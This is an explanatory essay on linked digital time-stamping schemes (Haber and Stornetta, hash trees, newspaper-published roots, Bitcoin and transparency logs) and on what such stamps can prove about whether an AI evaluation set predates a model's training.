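# Linked time-stamping and AI evaluation sets: what Haber and Stornetta's scheme can prove about dates

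## Time-stamps, hash functions and evaluation sets

A digital time-stamp is a small piece of data that lets anyone check that a computer file existed at a stated time. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a way to make such stamps so that even a dishonest issuer would struggle to put a false date on a file. They worked at Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, and had patents, business records and photographs in mind. Dates now matter in AI testing too, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without the ability that the testers wanted to measure. Testers therefore need to know whether the test or the training came first, and whether anyone can prove it.

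### Dating the data, not the medium

Before computers, proof of a date rested on paper. A scientist who wanted to show when she had an idea wrote it into a bound laboratory notebook, with dated entries one after another and no blank pages between them. The pages carried numbers and were sewn in, so nobody could add or remove one without leaving marks. If a notary stamped the book now and then, or a manager signed it, the record became stronger still. A cheaper custom was to mail a letter to oneself and leave it unopened, with the postmark as evidence that the contents were at least that old. (An envelope posted open and filled later would defeat this, but courts and colleagues could at least look at the flap.)

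Haber and Stornetta noticed that all such customs assume that an examiner can find traces of tampering on the physical object and that another party with a reputation for honesty has handled it. Digital files undermine both assumptions. Anyone can change a figure in a document, set the computer's clock back and save the file again without leaving a physical trace on the disk. The date displayed next to a file is no help either, since the owner can edit it too.

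From this they drew two requirements. The stamp has to attach to the data itself, whatever disk or tape holds it, so that a change to even a single bit is detectable. And nobody should be able to stamp a file with a false time.

Haber and Stornetta began with a deliberately naive solution, a "digital safety-deposit box". The client sends the whole document to a time-stamping service, which records the date and time it arrived and keeps a copy. If somebody later disputes the document, the parties compare it with the stored copy, and a match is evidence that nobody has changed it since the recorded date.

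This does the basic job, but Haber and Stornetta found four faults in it. It compromises privacy, because an eavesdropper can read the document on its way to the service, and the service can read it indefinitely afterwards. Long documents are expensive to send and store. An incompetent service can garble its copy, record the wrong time or lose the file, any of which ruins the client's claim. The fault they considered fundamental is that nothing prevents the service from conspiring with a client to record a false date.

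The privacy fault alone might rule out the box for the owner of a secret AI test, because she would have to give her questions to a stranger to prove that she had them.

### Hashes, collisions and signatures

A hash function removes most of the trouble with privacy and storage. It is a public procedure that turns any file, however long, into a short string of fixed length, the hash, which changes if any bit of the file changes. In symbols,

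h : {0,1}* → {0,1}ˡ

which means that h takes a string of zeros and ones of any length and returns exactly l of them. For SHA-256, a hash function in wide use today, l is 256, and people usually write the result as 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. One capital letter scrambles the whole string.

There are infinitely many possible files and only 2ˡ possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. Cryptographers call two such files a collision, and they call a hash function collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find one. Suppose a swindler found two leases with the same hash, one for a rent of $1,000 and the other for $10,000. He could get the $1,000 lease stamped and produce the $10,000 lease a year later, and the stamp would be valid for it too. If a 256-bit function has no special weakness, an ordinary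 computer has to hash something like 2¹²⁸ files before two of them match, which is more work than all the computers on Earth could do. As long as nobody can find a collision, a date on the hash is as good as a date on the file.

The other tool is the digital signature, which ties a message to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a secret key for making signatures and publishes a matching key for checking them. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly make one that passes. A signature on one message fails the check on any other. For example, a phone checks the manufacturer's signature on a software update before installing it.

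### The trusted service and its weak point

Hashes and signatures simplify the safety-deposit box scheme. The client computes the hash y = h(x) of her document x and sends only y. The service appends the date and time, signs the result and sends it back as a certificate. She can immediately check the hash, the time and the signature, and ask for a new certificate if any of them is wrong. The service doesn't need to keep any records.

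If somebody challenges the date years later, the client produces the document and the certificate. The challenger hashes the document, compares the result with the hash in the certificate and checks the signature. If the client cannot produce a matching document, she has no claim, because the hash y alone does not identify a document. The service never sees the document. It could learn the contents only by guessing them and hashing the guess, which is impractical for a long report but fairly easy for a one-word answer.

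*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) is an internet standard for services of this kind. It requires the service to stamp only hashes, to check nothing about a hash except its length, to leave the client's identity out of the certificate, and to use a trustworthy source of time. But the standard cannot ensure that an operator is honest, and it leaves clients to decide whether a service's policies are good enough for them.

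The trust problem remains, and it is arguably easier to overlook because a signed certificate looks official. The operator holds the signing key and can use it to sign any date. In December, as a favour to a client, the operator could sign her hash with a date in March. This is called back-dating, and it makes a file appear older than it is. The certificate will pass every check because it is identical to one the service really issued in March. A thief who steals the key can do the same. Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft nobody can trust any certificate signed with that key, including the honest ones. As remedies, they suggest keeping a record of every certificate the service has issued, which may help to separate genuine certificates from back-dated ones, or getting stamps from two different services.

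Haber and Stornetta stated the difficulty more generally. If a procedure can turn a document and some information about the time into a valid certificate, something must stop a forger from collecting the same information later and running the same procedure. Their main answer was linking, in which each new certificate contains data from earlier clients' requests, so the certificates form a chain with a fixed order.

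### Tests for AI models

An evaluation set, often called a benchmark, is a collection of questions or tasks for testing a model, together with the answers and the scoring rules. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and used GSM8K to show the parts. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school math word problems, and its scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. The scoring rule matters because if a tester accepts "12.0" where the key has "12", the same model with the same answers may get a different score.

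*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. An AI model's score can mislead in the same way, with the added difficulty that outsiders cannot inspect what the model was trained on.

In AI, this is called contamination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, defines it narrowly, as training a model on the same questions that testers use. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions. The wider definition seems better, because a student who has read a translation of an exam has still seen its questions. Test items reach a model in several ways. Software that collects training data from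 the web may copy a benchmark's files or a blog post that works through the solutions. Practice questions used in later training may resemble the test. Some developers may add test items on purpose to climb a ranking, but Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

The obvious defence is a held-out evaluation set, which its owners keep secret from the model and its developer until the test. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, launched a programme on this principle in July 2026. Data owners give the institute datasets that nobody else can get, developers submit their models, and the institute runs the tests as a neutral party in a closed environment. The programme started small, with three tests and results from one model.

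Testers can also spoil a set without any leak, by adjusting their prompts until the score looks good. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests that testers adjust their prompts on most of the items, typically 70–80%, and save the other 20–30% for the final reported score, without looking at them beforehand. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

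### How developers train a model

Training takes months and comes in stages, so "before training" does not refer to a definite moment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these stages. Developers first collect a huge number of examples from across the internet, then clean and filter them. During pretraining, the model processes this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

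Developers then tune the base model, a stage they call post-training. They may train it further on a specific dataset, such as a large collection of X-ray images, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. They typically alternate between tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. After release, they often keep tuning the model or connect it to databases of recent facts so that they don't have to repeat the pretraining. In practice the stages overlap, and developers can add new data long after pretraining has ended.

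Developers often publish a training cutoff, the date after which they say they collected no training data. *Claude Fable 5*, a specifications page from the American AI company Anthropic, gives one of its models a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026. An evaluation set from March 2026 would fall in the gap of more than four months between them. Whether such a set is older or younger than "the training" depends on which stage of training one means, and outsiders often know little about the stages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, Anthropic reports pretraining on large and diverse datasets and then "substantial post-training", but this description doesn't date either stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build most advanced models.

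### Four claims that a date might support

Suppose a testing institute publishes a new model's score on 500 secret safety questions, and adds that it time-stamped the questions in March. Readers could take that date as support for any of four claims:

1. The evaluation set existed before the model's training. If so, nobody wrote the questions around the weaknesses or strengths that this particular model turned out to have.

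2. The institute created the set after the developer had fixed the model, so that no further training could change it. Questions that nobody had yet written cannot have been in the training data. A set that existed before the training obviously cannot have this property as well, at least for the same model.

3. Nobody altered the set after seeing the results. An institute that quietly drops 20 awkward questions, or loosens a scoring rule, can move the score in either direction. Researchers in many fields guard against a related temptation with preregistration, in which they settle their methods and aims before they collect any data.

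4. The model never saw the set. This is probably what most readers want to know, because it would mean that the model did not get its score by remembering the questions.

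## How the linking scheme of 1991 works

Haber and Stornetta designed their scheme to constrain a service that is willing to lie for a client. It relies on the fact that nobody can predict which clients will ask for stamps, in what order, or what hashes they will send. If a certificate contains data from the request just before it, the service must have made the certificate after that request arrived. If the next certificate contains data from this one, the service must have received the request for this one before it made the next.

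### What goes into a certificate

A request consists of the hash yₙ of the client's file and her identification number idₙ. The subscript n is the request's place in the sequence, so y₁₀₃ is the hash in the 103rd request that the service has received. The service replies with a signed certificate, s = σ(Cₙ), where σ stands for signing and

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ).

Before the semicolon come the sequence number, the time, the client's number and the hash. A service that merely signs dates would include much the same. Linking adds Lₙ, the linking information:

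Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

The linking information consists of the time, client number and hash from the previous request, together with a hash of that request's own linking information. The service uses a collision-resistant hash function H, which need not be the function h that clients use to hash their files.

The term H(Lₙ₋₁) ties Lₙ to every earlier link. Lₙ₋₁ contains H(Lₙ₋₂), which the service computed from Lₙ₋₂, which contains H(Lₙ₋₃), and so on back to the beginning. If one character of the fifth client's file had been different, every later linking hash would have been different too. The certificates don't get longer as the chain grows. *Digital document time-stamping with catenate certificate*, a patent Haber and Stornetta filed in 1991, suggests starting the chain from a hash of the service's own identification.

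After processing the next request, the service completes our client's stamp by sending her idₙ₊₁, the number of the client who made that request. She needs this number because that client now holds a certificate containing her hash. As with a simple signed stamp, she also has to check her own certificate, including the time. The time check is easy to skip, but linking relies on clients doing it.

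### Four clients and an evaluation set

Suppose four clients use the service on the morning of March 12, 2026. A law firm stamps a contract and a photographer stamps a picture. Then the testing institute stamps a file containing its 500 secret safety questions, the answers and the scoring rules. Finally, a chemist stamps a page of her notebook. The hashes below are invented and only four characters long.

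| n | Client (id) | tₙ | yₙ | Lₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Law firm (7) | 10:02 | a3f1 | data from request 100, H(L₁₀₀) |
| 102 | Photographer (22) | 10:09 | 7c09 | 10:02, 7, a3f1, H(L₁₀₁) |
| 103 | Testing institute (58) | 10:15 | e5d2 | 10:09, 22, 7c09, H(L₁₀₂) |
| 104 | Chemist (31) | 10:21 | 90b4 | 10:15, 58, e5d2, H(L₁₀₃) |

In December, a model developer doubts that the questions are that old. The institute shows him the file, its certificate and the number 31. He hashes the file, finds e5d2 in the certificate and checks the signature. This shows only that the service vouches for the date, so he asks client 31, the chemist, for her certificate. Its linking information, L₁₀₄, should contain 10:15, 58 and e5d2. He also hashes L₁₀₃, from the institute's certificate, and compares the result with the last entry in L₁₀₄. If everything matches and he is still suspicious, the chemist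 can tell him which client came after her, and he can repeat the check with that client and the ones that follow.

He can also follow the links backwards. L₁₀₃ contains the number 22, so he contacts the photographer, whose certificate should contain 10:09 and 7c09. The photographer's linking information should hash to the last entry in L₁₀₃, and the service should have told the photographer that client 58 came next. He can then continue to the law firm, and none of these people needs to see the questions.

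### Forging a date afterwards or in advance

Suppose that the institute rewrites 20 questions in December and wants the new file, with hash b86e, to carry the March date. The service agrees to help and can quickly sign a new certificate 103 with b86e in place of e5d2. But the chemist has had a certificate containing e5d2 since March. The institute and the service would have to persuade her to destroy it and present a false one with b86e in its linking information. That would change L₁₀₄ and therefore H(L₁₀₄), but client 105 has had the original H(L₁₀₄) since March. So client 105 would also need a false certificate, as would the client behind every later request up to December.

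They could stop after the chemist if they found a false L₁₀₄ with the same hash as the real one. Finding such a collision for H should be infeasible, and they would still need the chemist's help. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, likewise conclude that inserting a document into the middle of a chain unnoticed would require both significant collusion and breaking the hash function.

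Forward-dating, which makes a file appear newer than it is, fails for another reason. Suppose that in March the institute wants a certificate for June, so that its questions seem to postdate a model released in May. The certificate would have to contain data from the last request before it in June, and in March the service doesn't have that data. Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, notes that the argument assumes enough uncertainty about future requests, beyond the service's control. One accomplice who promises to make the preceding request is not enough, because H(Lₙ₋₁) depends on every request between March and June. A single honest client with an unpredictable file would spoil the plan. (The institute could of course keep its old file in a drawer and have it stamped in June, which no time-stamping scheme can prevent.)

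### Linking to several neighbours

The scheme has an awkward practical weakness. If the chemist has lost her certificate or doesn't answer the phone, the developer cannot take even one step forward from the institute's stamp. Haber and Stornetta therefore described a second variant, which they thought might be preferable in practice. It links each request to the k requests before it instead of just one:

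Lₙ = [(tₙ₋ₖ, idₙ₋ₖ, yₙ₋ₖ, H(Lₙ₋ₖ)); … ; (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))].

After the next k requests, the service sends the client a list of the people who made them, (idₙ₊₁, …, idₙ₊ₖ). Each of them holds a copy of her hash, and a challenger can ask any of them for it. If k is 10 and he picks the fourth, that client's own list of ten includes four people who weren't on the first list, so he can continue the check with them.

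Extra links make the scheme much more reliable. If half of all clients lose their certificates, independently of one another, a single link fails half of the time. With ten links, all ten neighbours lose their certificates in only about one case in 1,000.

Forgery also gets harder, according to Haber and Stornetta, because a forger would now need a k-wise collision, meaning k inputs with the same hash, whereas a single link requires only two. They suggested that designers might therefore be able to use a weaker hash function, but left the question to future work.

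In return, the client waits longer for the complete stamp, and her certificate is bigger. People in the 1990s considered the size a real drawback. With ten links and 256-bit hashes, the hashes in the linking information take up 640 bytes, which hardly matters now.

### Fake chains and forked chains

Haber and Stornetta conceded one attack. A dishonest service can fabricate a run of certificates, with invented or bribed clients on either side of the false one. All the links match because the service made them together. If the developer gives up after 50 calls in each direction, the service needs about 100 people who will answer the phone and lie convincingly. Finding them is much harder than producing the certificates, but it may be easier now that a "client" can be a program that answers over the internet.

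In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) have a challenger follow the chain until he reaches a certificate he trusts, such as one of his own. If that certificate is later than the disputed one, its linking hash depends on the disputed one, and no fake chain can lead to it without a collision. But at 1,000 requests a day, with one trustworthy certificate a month, he might have to check 30,000 certificates. Bayer and colleagues introduced hash trees and published roots largely to reduce this work.

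Just (1998), in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, found an attack that requires only the service and one client. It is easier than the fake chain, which Haber and Stornetta had wrongly called the only possible way to cheat.

Suppose the institute regularly stamped meaningless files, and e5d2 was the hash of one of them. In December the service makes a second certificate 103. It contains b86e, the time 10:15 on March 12 and the genuine L₁₀₃, copied from the original. The chain now forks after the photographer. One branch runs through e5d2 to the chemist and everyone after her. The other runs through b86e, and the service attaches some of December's honest clients to it.

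A developer who follows the chain backwards from b86e reaches the photographer, who truthfully confirms that client 58 came next. If he follows it forwards, he finds real clients with real certificates. The conspirators have not invented any clients or found a collision.

The fork does leave traces. The certificate after the forged one is dated nine months later, which should make a careful challenger suspicious, but the 1991 protocol sets no maximum gap. Some clients on the two branches have the same sequence numbers, though only somebody who compared certificates from both branches would notice. The best test is to pick an honest certificate from, say, July and ask for an unbroken chain from the institute's certificate to that one. No such chain exists, because July's certificates all descend from e5d2.

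According to Just, the collision resistance of H does not by itself free clients from having to trust the service. This seems right for the 1991 protocol as written. Linking to k neighbours makes the attack harder, since the institute must either have stamped k meaningless files in a row or recruit k more accomplices, but it doesn't remove the problem. He proposed two remedies. Challengers can compare pairs of certificates along the chain instead of relying on the time in a single certificate. Or the service can publish its chain, for example in a newspaper, so that a second branch can be detected. He stressed that publication is then a necessary part of the scheme.

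### Order and clock time

Just's attack works because the developer relies on the time in the certificate, which linking does not directly secure. Linking secures the order in which the hashes reached the service, first the photographer's, then the institute's, then the chemist's. People may have written the files in a different order. The time tₙ is the service's assertion. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (1998), in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, warn against taking it for granted and leave it out of their linking formula.

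Only the neighbouring requests constrain tₙ. If the service wrote 08:15 in the institute's certificate instead of 10:15, a challenger who looked at the photographer's certificate would see that the times were out of order. But if the service wrote 10:20, nobody could tell, because 10:20 still falls between the photographer's 10:09 and the chemist's 10:21. The service could also run its clock two hours slow all morning, but this would go unnoticed only if every client overlooked the wrong time in her own certificate.

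So the institute's stamp can be dated only to the interval between the nearest clients who checked theirs. Massias, Serret Avila and Quisquater (1999), in *Timestamps*, want clients to check at once for this reason. They also set a stricter standard for outsiders, under which someone who doesn't trust the service can accept only the clock times of values published in a newspaper or similar medium, and must treat the times in between as the service's unverified claims.

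Clients need a reliable clock of their own for this, but their clocks can be wrong too. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes an experimental internet protocol that gives a computer the approximate time securely, even if it starts without an estimate of the time, and lets it report time servers that give inconsistent times.

The precision of the dates depends on how often requests arrive. *Method for secure time-stamping of digital documents*, a patent Haber and Stornetta filed in 1990, gives an example in which client 172 makes a request at 16:37:41 and the previous request came in at 16:32:30. The link to the previous request would also fit a time up to about five minutes earlier than the one stated. A service with 1,000 evenly spaced requests a day gets one every 86 seconds, so the previous and next requests place each stamp within a window of just under three minutes. With one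 request a week, the window is two weeks. Haber and Stornetta therefore recommended linking for services that receive many documents relative to the precision that clients need.

For the institute, two weeks may be good enough if the developer started collecting training data in the summer. In other disputes, minutes matter. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a study in which the researchers wrote down their plan before each step, hashed it and put the hash in the Bitcoin ledger, a public record that many computers maintain together. For four of the steps, the ledger entry is older than the first results. For three others, it came 5 to 22 minutes after them, so those stamps, though genuine, can't show that the plan came first. The only evidence for that is the researchers' own logs, as they disclosed themselves.

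A sceptic who plans ahead can use the order of the chain to date a stamp without trusting the service's clock. Buldas and colleagues suggest that she have the service stamp a nonce, a random string so long that nobody can have submitted it before, and note the time herself. A developer that expected to argue about test dates could do this every Monday. If the institute's certificate lay between two consecutive nonces in the chain, the developer's own records would show in which week the hash had arrived.

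### What signatures add

Haber and Stornetta remark that how linking constrains time does not depend on digital signatures, and in their 1990 patent they call the service's signature possibly superfluous in practice. The e5d2 in the chemist's certificate fixes the institute's place in the sequence, whether or not anyone signed the certificate. This is an advantage over a service that only signs dates. A thief who steals the signing key can still sign a certificate with a March date, but it won't be consistent with the certificates that the neighbours already hold.

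The 1991 patent drops the signature entirely. The service keeps a running value V, and for each request it computes

Vₙ = H(Vₙ₋₁, n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ)

and puts Vₙ on the client's certificate. In the example that Haber and Stornetta give, request 1328 arrives at 19:46:28 and request 1329 at 19:57:52. To prove the second date, the client looks up V₁₃₂₈ in the service's records, adds the details of her own request and her document's hash, and hashes everything together. The result should be the value on her certificate. If somebody alleges that the service falsified that value later, the client after her can run the same computation for request 1330, which comes out right only if V₁₃₂₉ is genuine. The price is that the service now has to keep records, which the signed version avoids.

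Signatures are still useful because anyone with a laptop can compute a long, consistent chain of hashes and claim that it is the service's history. Signatures limit this forgery to people who hold the signing key. Without signatures, challengers need another way to recognise the real chain, such as records that many people have copied.

### Witnesses chosen by the hash

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme, distributed trust, can do without a central service. Clients witness one another's files, and the hash of a file determines who its witnesses are. The scheme uses a pseudorandom generator, a procedure G that stretches a short input into a long output that nobody can feasibly distinguish from random data. The client puts in her hash y and reads the output as a list of k client numbers:

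G(y) = (id₁, id₂, …, idₖ).

She sends her request to all k of them. Each one replies with a signed message, sⱼ = σⱼ(t, id, y), which contains the current time, her number and her hash. Her stamp is the request and the k signatures. A challenger can compute G(y), look up those clients in a public directory and check their signatures without contacting anyone. The 1990 patent has an example with 1,000 clients and three witnesses, in which the document's hash leads to clients 487, 571 and 598.

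To back-date a file, the client needs k witnesses who will all sign a false time. She cannot choose them, but she can add a space somewhere in the file to get a new hash, and with it a new list of witnesses, until everyone on the list is corruptible. If a fraction α of all clients is corruptible, a random list of k clients is entirely corruptible with probability αᵏ, so she has to try α⁻ᵏ hashes on average. With three witnesses and half of the clients corruptible, she needs an average of only eight tries.

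The number of tries rises quickly with k, however. Haber and Stornetta point out that even a very pessimistic α of 90% is manageable. With 527 witnesses, the search would then take about 2⁸⁰ tries, since 0.9⁻⁵²⁷ is slightly more than 2⁸⁰. If only half of the clients are corruptible, 80 witnesses are enough. Designers now generally aim for closer to 2¹²⁸ tries, which would require 843 witnesses at 90%.

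Haber and Stornetta add that the forger also has to find a plausible document for each hash she tries. This requirement gives an evaluation set little protection, because a file of 500 questions easily has 80 places where an extra space makes no difference to the reader, and those alone give 2⁸⁰ versions that read the same.

The larger difficulty is getting 527 clients to answer promptly. Haber and Stornetta suggested accepting a stamp when only some of the k clients reply, but k must then be larger to give the same security. Massias and colleagues reported in 1999 that every commercial time-stamping service relied on a central party instead.

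Later designs use fewer and more dependable witnesses. Bonnecaze (2005), in *A Distributed Time Stamping Scheme*, proposes a network of independently run servers, in which the client needs more matching signatures than there could be faulty servers. If at most 10 of 31 servers are faulty, 11 signatures on the same time guarantee that at least one comes from a server that isn't faulty, and a forger gains nothing by trying different hashes. Witnesses can also guard against forks. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes independent witnesses for public logs, such as those of firmware releases. The witnesses confirm that they have all seen the same log, without judging its entries. If a user requires enough of these confirmations, the operator cannot easily show different histories to different people.

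Distributed trust gives the client a complete stamp as soon as the witnesses reply, and she never depends on a neighbour's old files. But the stamps can be put in order only by comparing the times in them. If two rival inventors have stamps a few seconds apart from witnesses with slightly different clocks, nobody can tell who was first, whereas a single linked chain would settle it. Bayer and colleagues therefore imagined using the methods together. A company would link its own records in a chain and send the latest value to a shared service at regular intervals. The service would combine many of these values in a hash tree, and randomly chosen witnesses would sign the root.

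## Hash trees, published roots and public ledgers

Bayer and colleagues used a hash tree to cut a search through N certificates to about log₂ N steps, which reduces 30,000 steps to about 15. A hash tree combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Programmers usually call it a Merkle tree, after Ralph Merkle, who used one in 1980 to authenticate a directory of public keys.

Bayer and colleagues compared the tree to a tournament in which each time-stamping request is a player. No library will record every routine request, but many people can keep note of a single winner. Each player can later prove she took part by remembering a short list of opponents.

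### From four hashes to a thousand questions

Take the four clients of March 12 again. Instead of chaining their hashes, the service combines the law firm's hash with the photographer's, and the testing institute's with the chemist's. Then it combines the two results:

A = H(a3f1, 7c09)

B = H(e5d2, 90b4)

R = H(A, B)

The service publishes the root R. The institute keeps its file and two hashes, 90b4 and A, with a note of which side each one goes on, because H(e5d2, 90b4) and H(90b4, e5d2) are different. In December the sceptical developer hashes the file and gets e5d2. He combines it with 90b4 to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the published root. He doesn't need to contact the chemist. If the institute had changed a question since March, the calculation could end in R only if somebody had found a collision in one of the steps.

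Doubling the number of clients adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. With N clients, a proof needs log₂ N hashes, rounded up.

The institute can also build a tree of its own. Suppose its evaluation set has grown to 1,000 items, each with an answer and a scoring rule. If the institute hashes each item separately and combines the hashes in a tree, it can reveal a single item and prove that it belonged to the set, whereas a challenger would need the whole file to check a single hash of all the items. The tree has ten levels, which is enough for up to 1,024 items. The proof for one item consists of ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, plus ten bits to record whether each hash goes on the left or the right. The hashes would take 352 bytes for a set of 2,000 items and 640 bytes for a million. Building the tree for 1,000 items takes about 2,000 hash computations, which a laptop finishes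 almost instantly.

The institute could then answer a complaint about question 417 without revealing the other 999, although the proof includes the hash of a neighbouring question, which might help somebody guess that question if it is short.

Trees can also be nested. The institute sends only its own root to the time-stamping service, which enters it in a larger tree. Bayer and colleagues imagined local groups running local trees. The eastern and western hemispheres would each produce a root every hour, and anyone could combine the two. No central office would have to run the system or profit from it. With a million clients in a day, 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, would connect question 417 to that day's root.

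### Printing the root

The developer still has to know that R is the genuine root, and when it became public. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing at least one root a day in a newspaper advertisement, since libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm. To replace a printed root, a forger would have to alter copies in many places. A client who keeps her document and her short list of hashes can use the newspaper to prove the document's date, even if the service was dishonest or has gone out of business. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta assume only that the hash function is secure and that certain hash values stay available, so nobody has to trust an agent or keep a key secret.

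Publication also exposes the forks that Just described, because a second branch leads to a different root from the one in the newspaper.

The tree proves less about order than the chain does. Suppose the institute stamped its scoring rules and the model's answers on the same day, and wants to prove that it settled the rules before it read the answers. Both stamps belong to the same round, meaning the set of requests that share a root. Their positions in the tree don't prove which came first, because the service chooses the positions. Buldas and colleagues point out that a client who wants to know the order within a round has to trust the service unconditionally. Rounds can be made very short, and Digital Notary, a commercial system of the 1990s, used rounds of one second. But if few requests arrive in that second, each stamp becomes expensive.

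The order of the rounds themselves is secure if each published value also depends on the one before, as in the version that Buldas and colleagues describe:

Rᵣ = H(root of round r, Rᵣ₋₁).

Bayer and colleagues accepted that linear linking is still the most straightforward method when the exact order matters, and gave the laboratory notebook as their example.

### Two links instead of one

Buldas and colleagues wanted the exact order of a chain and the short proofs of a tree. In their binary linking scheme, each stamp includes hashes from two earlier stamps. One is the stamp immediately before it, which preserves the sequence. The other is usually further back and works as a shortcut.

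A fixed formula determines the shortcuts, so the service cannot choose them to suit a client. For example, stamp 30 links to stamps 29 and 15, and stamp 15 links to stamps 14 and 0, where 0 is the starting value. To show that stamp 14 came before stamp 30, a challenger follows the links from 30 to 15 to 14, which takes two steps instead of the 16 needed in a simple chain.

Some pairs of stamps have less direct routes between them. The shortest route from stamp 10 back to stamp 4 is 10, 7, 6, 5, 4. But Buldas and colleagues proved that the shortest route between any two stamps numbered below 2ᵏ, where k is greater than 2, has at most 3k − 5 steps. For the first million stamps, the limit is 55 steps.

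Each client receives a certificate containing the hashes that connect her stamp to the values published at the beginning and end of its round, so the challenger doesn't have to collect them from other clients either. For the millionth stamp, these hashes take up less than four kilobytes. Anyone with two certificates from the same round can work out which stamp came first.

The scheme also gives an honest service a defence against forged stamps, which a service that only signs dates lacks. If somebody produces a stamp that the service never issued, the service can present every stamp from that round, show that the disputed one isn't among them, and recompute the value it printed in the newspaper.

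### The services in use

A client who wants a stamp today has several options. Surety, a company that grew out of Bellcore, has sold a version of the tree scheme since 1995. Many other companies issue signed stamps under RFC 3161, the internet standard by Adams and colleagues. OpenTimestamps is free and uses the Bitcoin ledger. Transparency logs are public lists whose operators may add entries but not alter existing ones.

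| System | Linked? | What the clock time rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Surety | Yes | The date of a newspaper, with Surety's word for times in between |
| RFC 3161 services | Not required | The signer's word |
| OpenTimestamps | Yes, through Bitcoin | The time of a Bitcoin block |
| Transparency logs | Yes | The operator's word, unless outsiders also record the roots |

According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company combines hashes that arrive at the same instant into a tree and adds the result to a chain. Each value in the chain depends on every hash Surety has processed up to then. Once a week, Surety publishes the latest value in *The New York Times*. Clients normally check a stamp through Surety, but they can also check it with only the stamp and the printed value.

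Surety says that printing a hash value in the newspaper each week makes it impossible for anyone, including the company itself, to back-date a stamp. The claim is fair for back-dating past a printed value but too strong for back-dating within a week, because someone who has only the newspaper cannot tell whether a stamp was made on Monday or Thursday.

It is unclear whether the advertisement still runs. In *Genesis of Blockchain*, an undated conversation, Haber says that the first one appeared in the national Sunday edition in 1995 and that the chain "is still running". *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, an October 2019 report by the New York accountants' association NYSSCPA, describes him showing an audience one of the advertisements. Surety's website describes the weekly value in the present tense, but the page is undated. Anyone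 who plans to rely on Surety in 2026 can check a current Sunday edition for the advertisement.

Signed stamps under RFC 3161 require the most trust in the operator, but the client gets a complete stamp within seconds, without waiting for a newspaper. The client can limit the risk of back-dating by having the certificate stamped in a public ledger. If the certificate states 10:15 and the ledger entry dates from 14:00 the same day, the operator could have back-dated the file by less than four hours.

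#### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

Thousands of computers copy and check the ledger of Bitcoin, a digital currency. New entries arrive in blocks, on average one every ten minutes, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. To add a block, a computer must try an enormous number of versions until it finds one whose hash falls below a set threshold, a process called mining. A forger who changed an old block would have to redo that work for it and every later block while the rest of the network kept adding new ones.

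The cryptographer Jean-Jacques Quisquater thinks the work of Haber, Stornetta and Bayer lacks only two features of a blockchain, mining and a way to resolve forks. He describes Surety as a trusted third party and the newspaper as its public ledger. Bitcoin replaces both, because no single company decides what goes into the next block.

Each entry in Bitcoin costs a fee, so OpenTimestamps runs public servers that combine hashes from many users in a tree and put only the root in the ledger. The user keeps the hashes that lead from her file to that root. Once the block exists, she no longer needs the server. A dishonest server can at worst lose or delay her request.

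Trees make this practical on a large scale. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) describes stamping 339 billion snapshots of web pages from Common Crawl, an archive that goes back 18 years. The archive had already grouped the hashes of its snapshots into about 134 million blocks of up to 3,000 entries, so the project hashed those blocks and stamped the results in a single batch. In a simple binary tree, 27 hashes would connect any one of the block hashes to the root.

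The stamp proves that each snapshot existed on September 26, 2026. If Common Crawl says it captured a page in 2012, the ledger provides no evidence for that date. A forger with access to the archive could have altered the page in 2025, and the altered version would still have received a valid stamp.

#### Transparency logs

The operator of a transparency log keeps all entries in one growing hash tree and regularly signs and publishes the tree's root. Anyone can ask for a proof that an entry is in the tree. Anyone who saved an older root can also ask for a proof that the operator hasn't changed the older entries.

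Suppose a log had four entries last week, with the root R₄, and has eight entries today. The operator supplies Q, the combined hash of the four new entries. Today's root should equal H(R₄, Q). If the operator had deleted or replaced one of the first four entries, the two would not match. For other sizes the proof needs a few more hashes but works the same way.

So the log fixes the order of its entries much as a chain does. But the operator can still write a false time next to a new entry, or show different trees to different people. The independent witnesses described earlier address the problem of different trees, and they also limit false times if they record when they saw each root.

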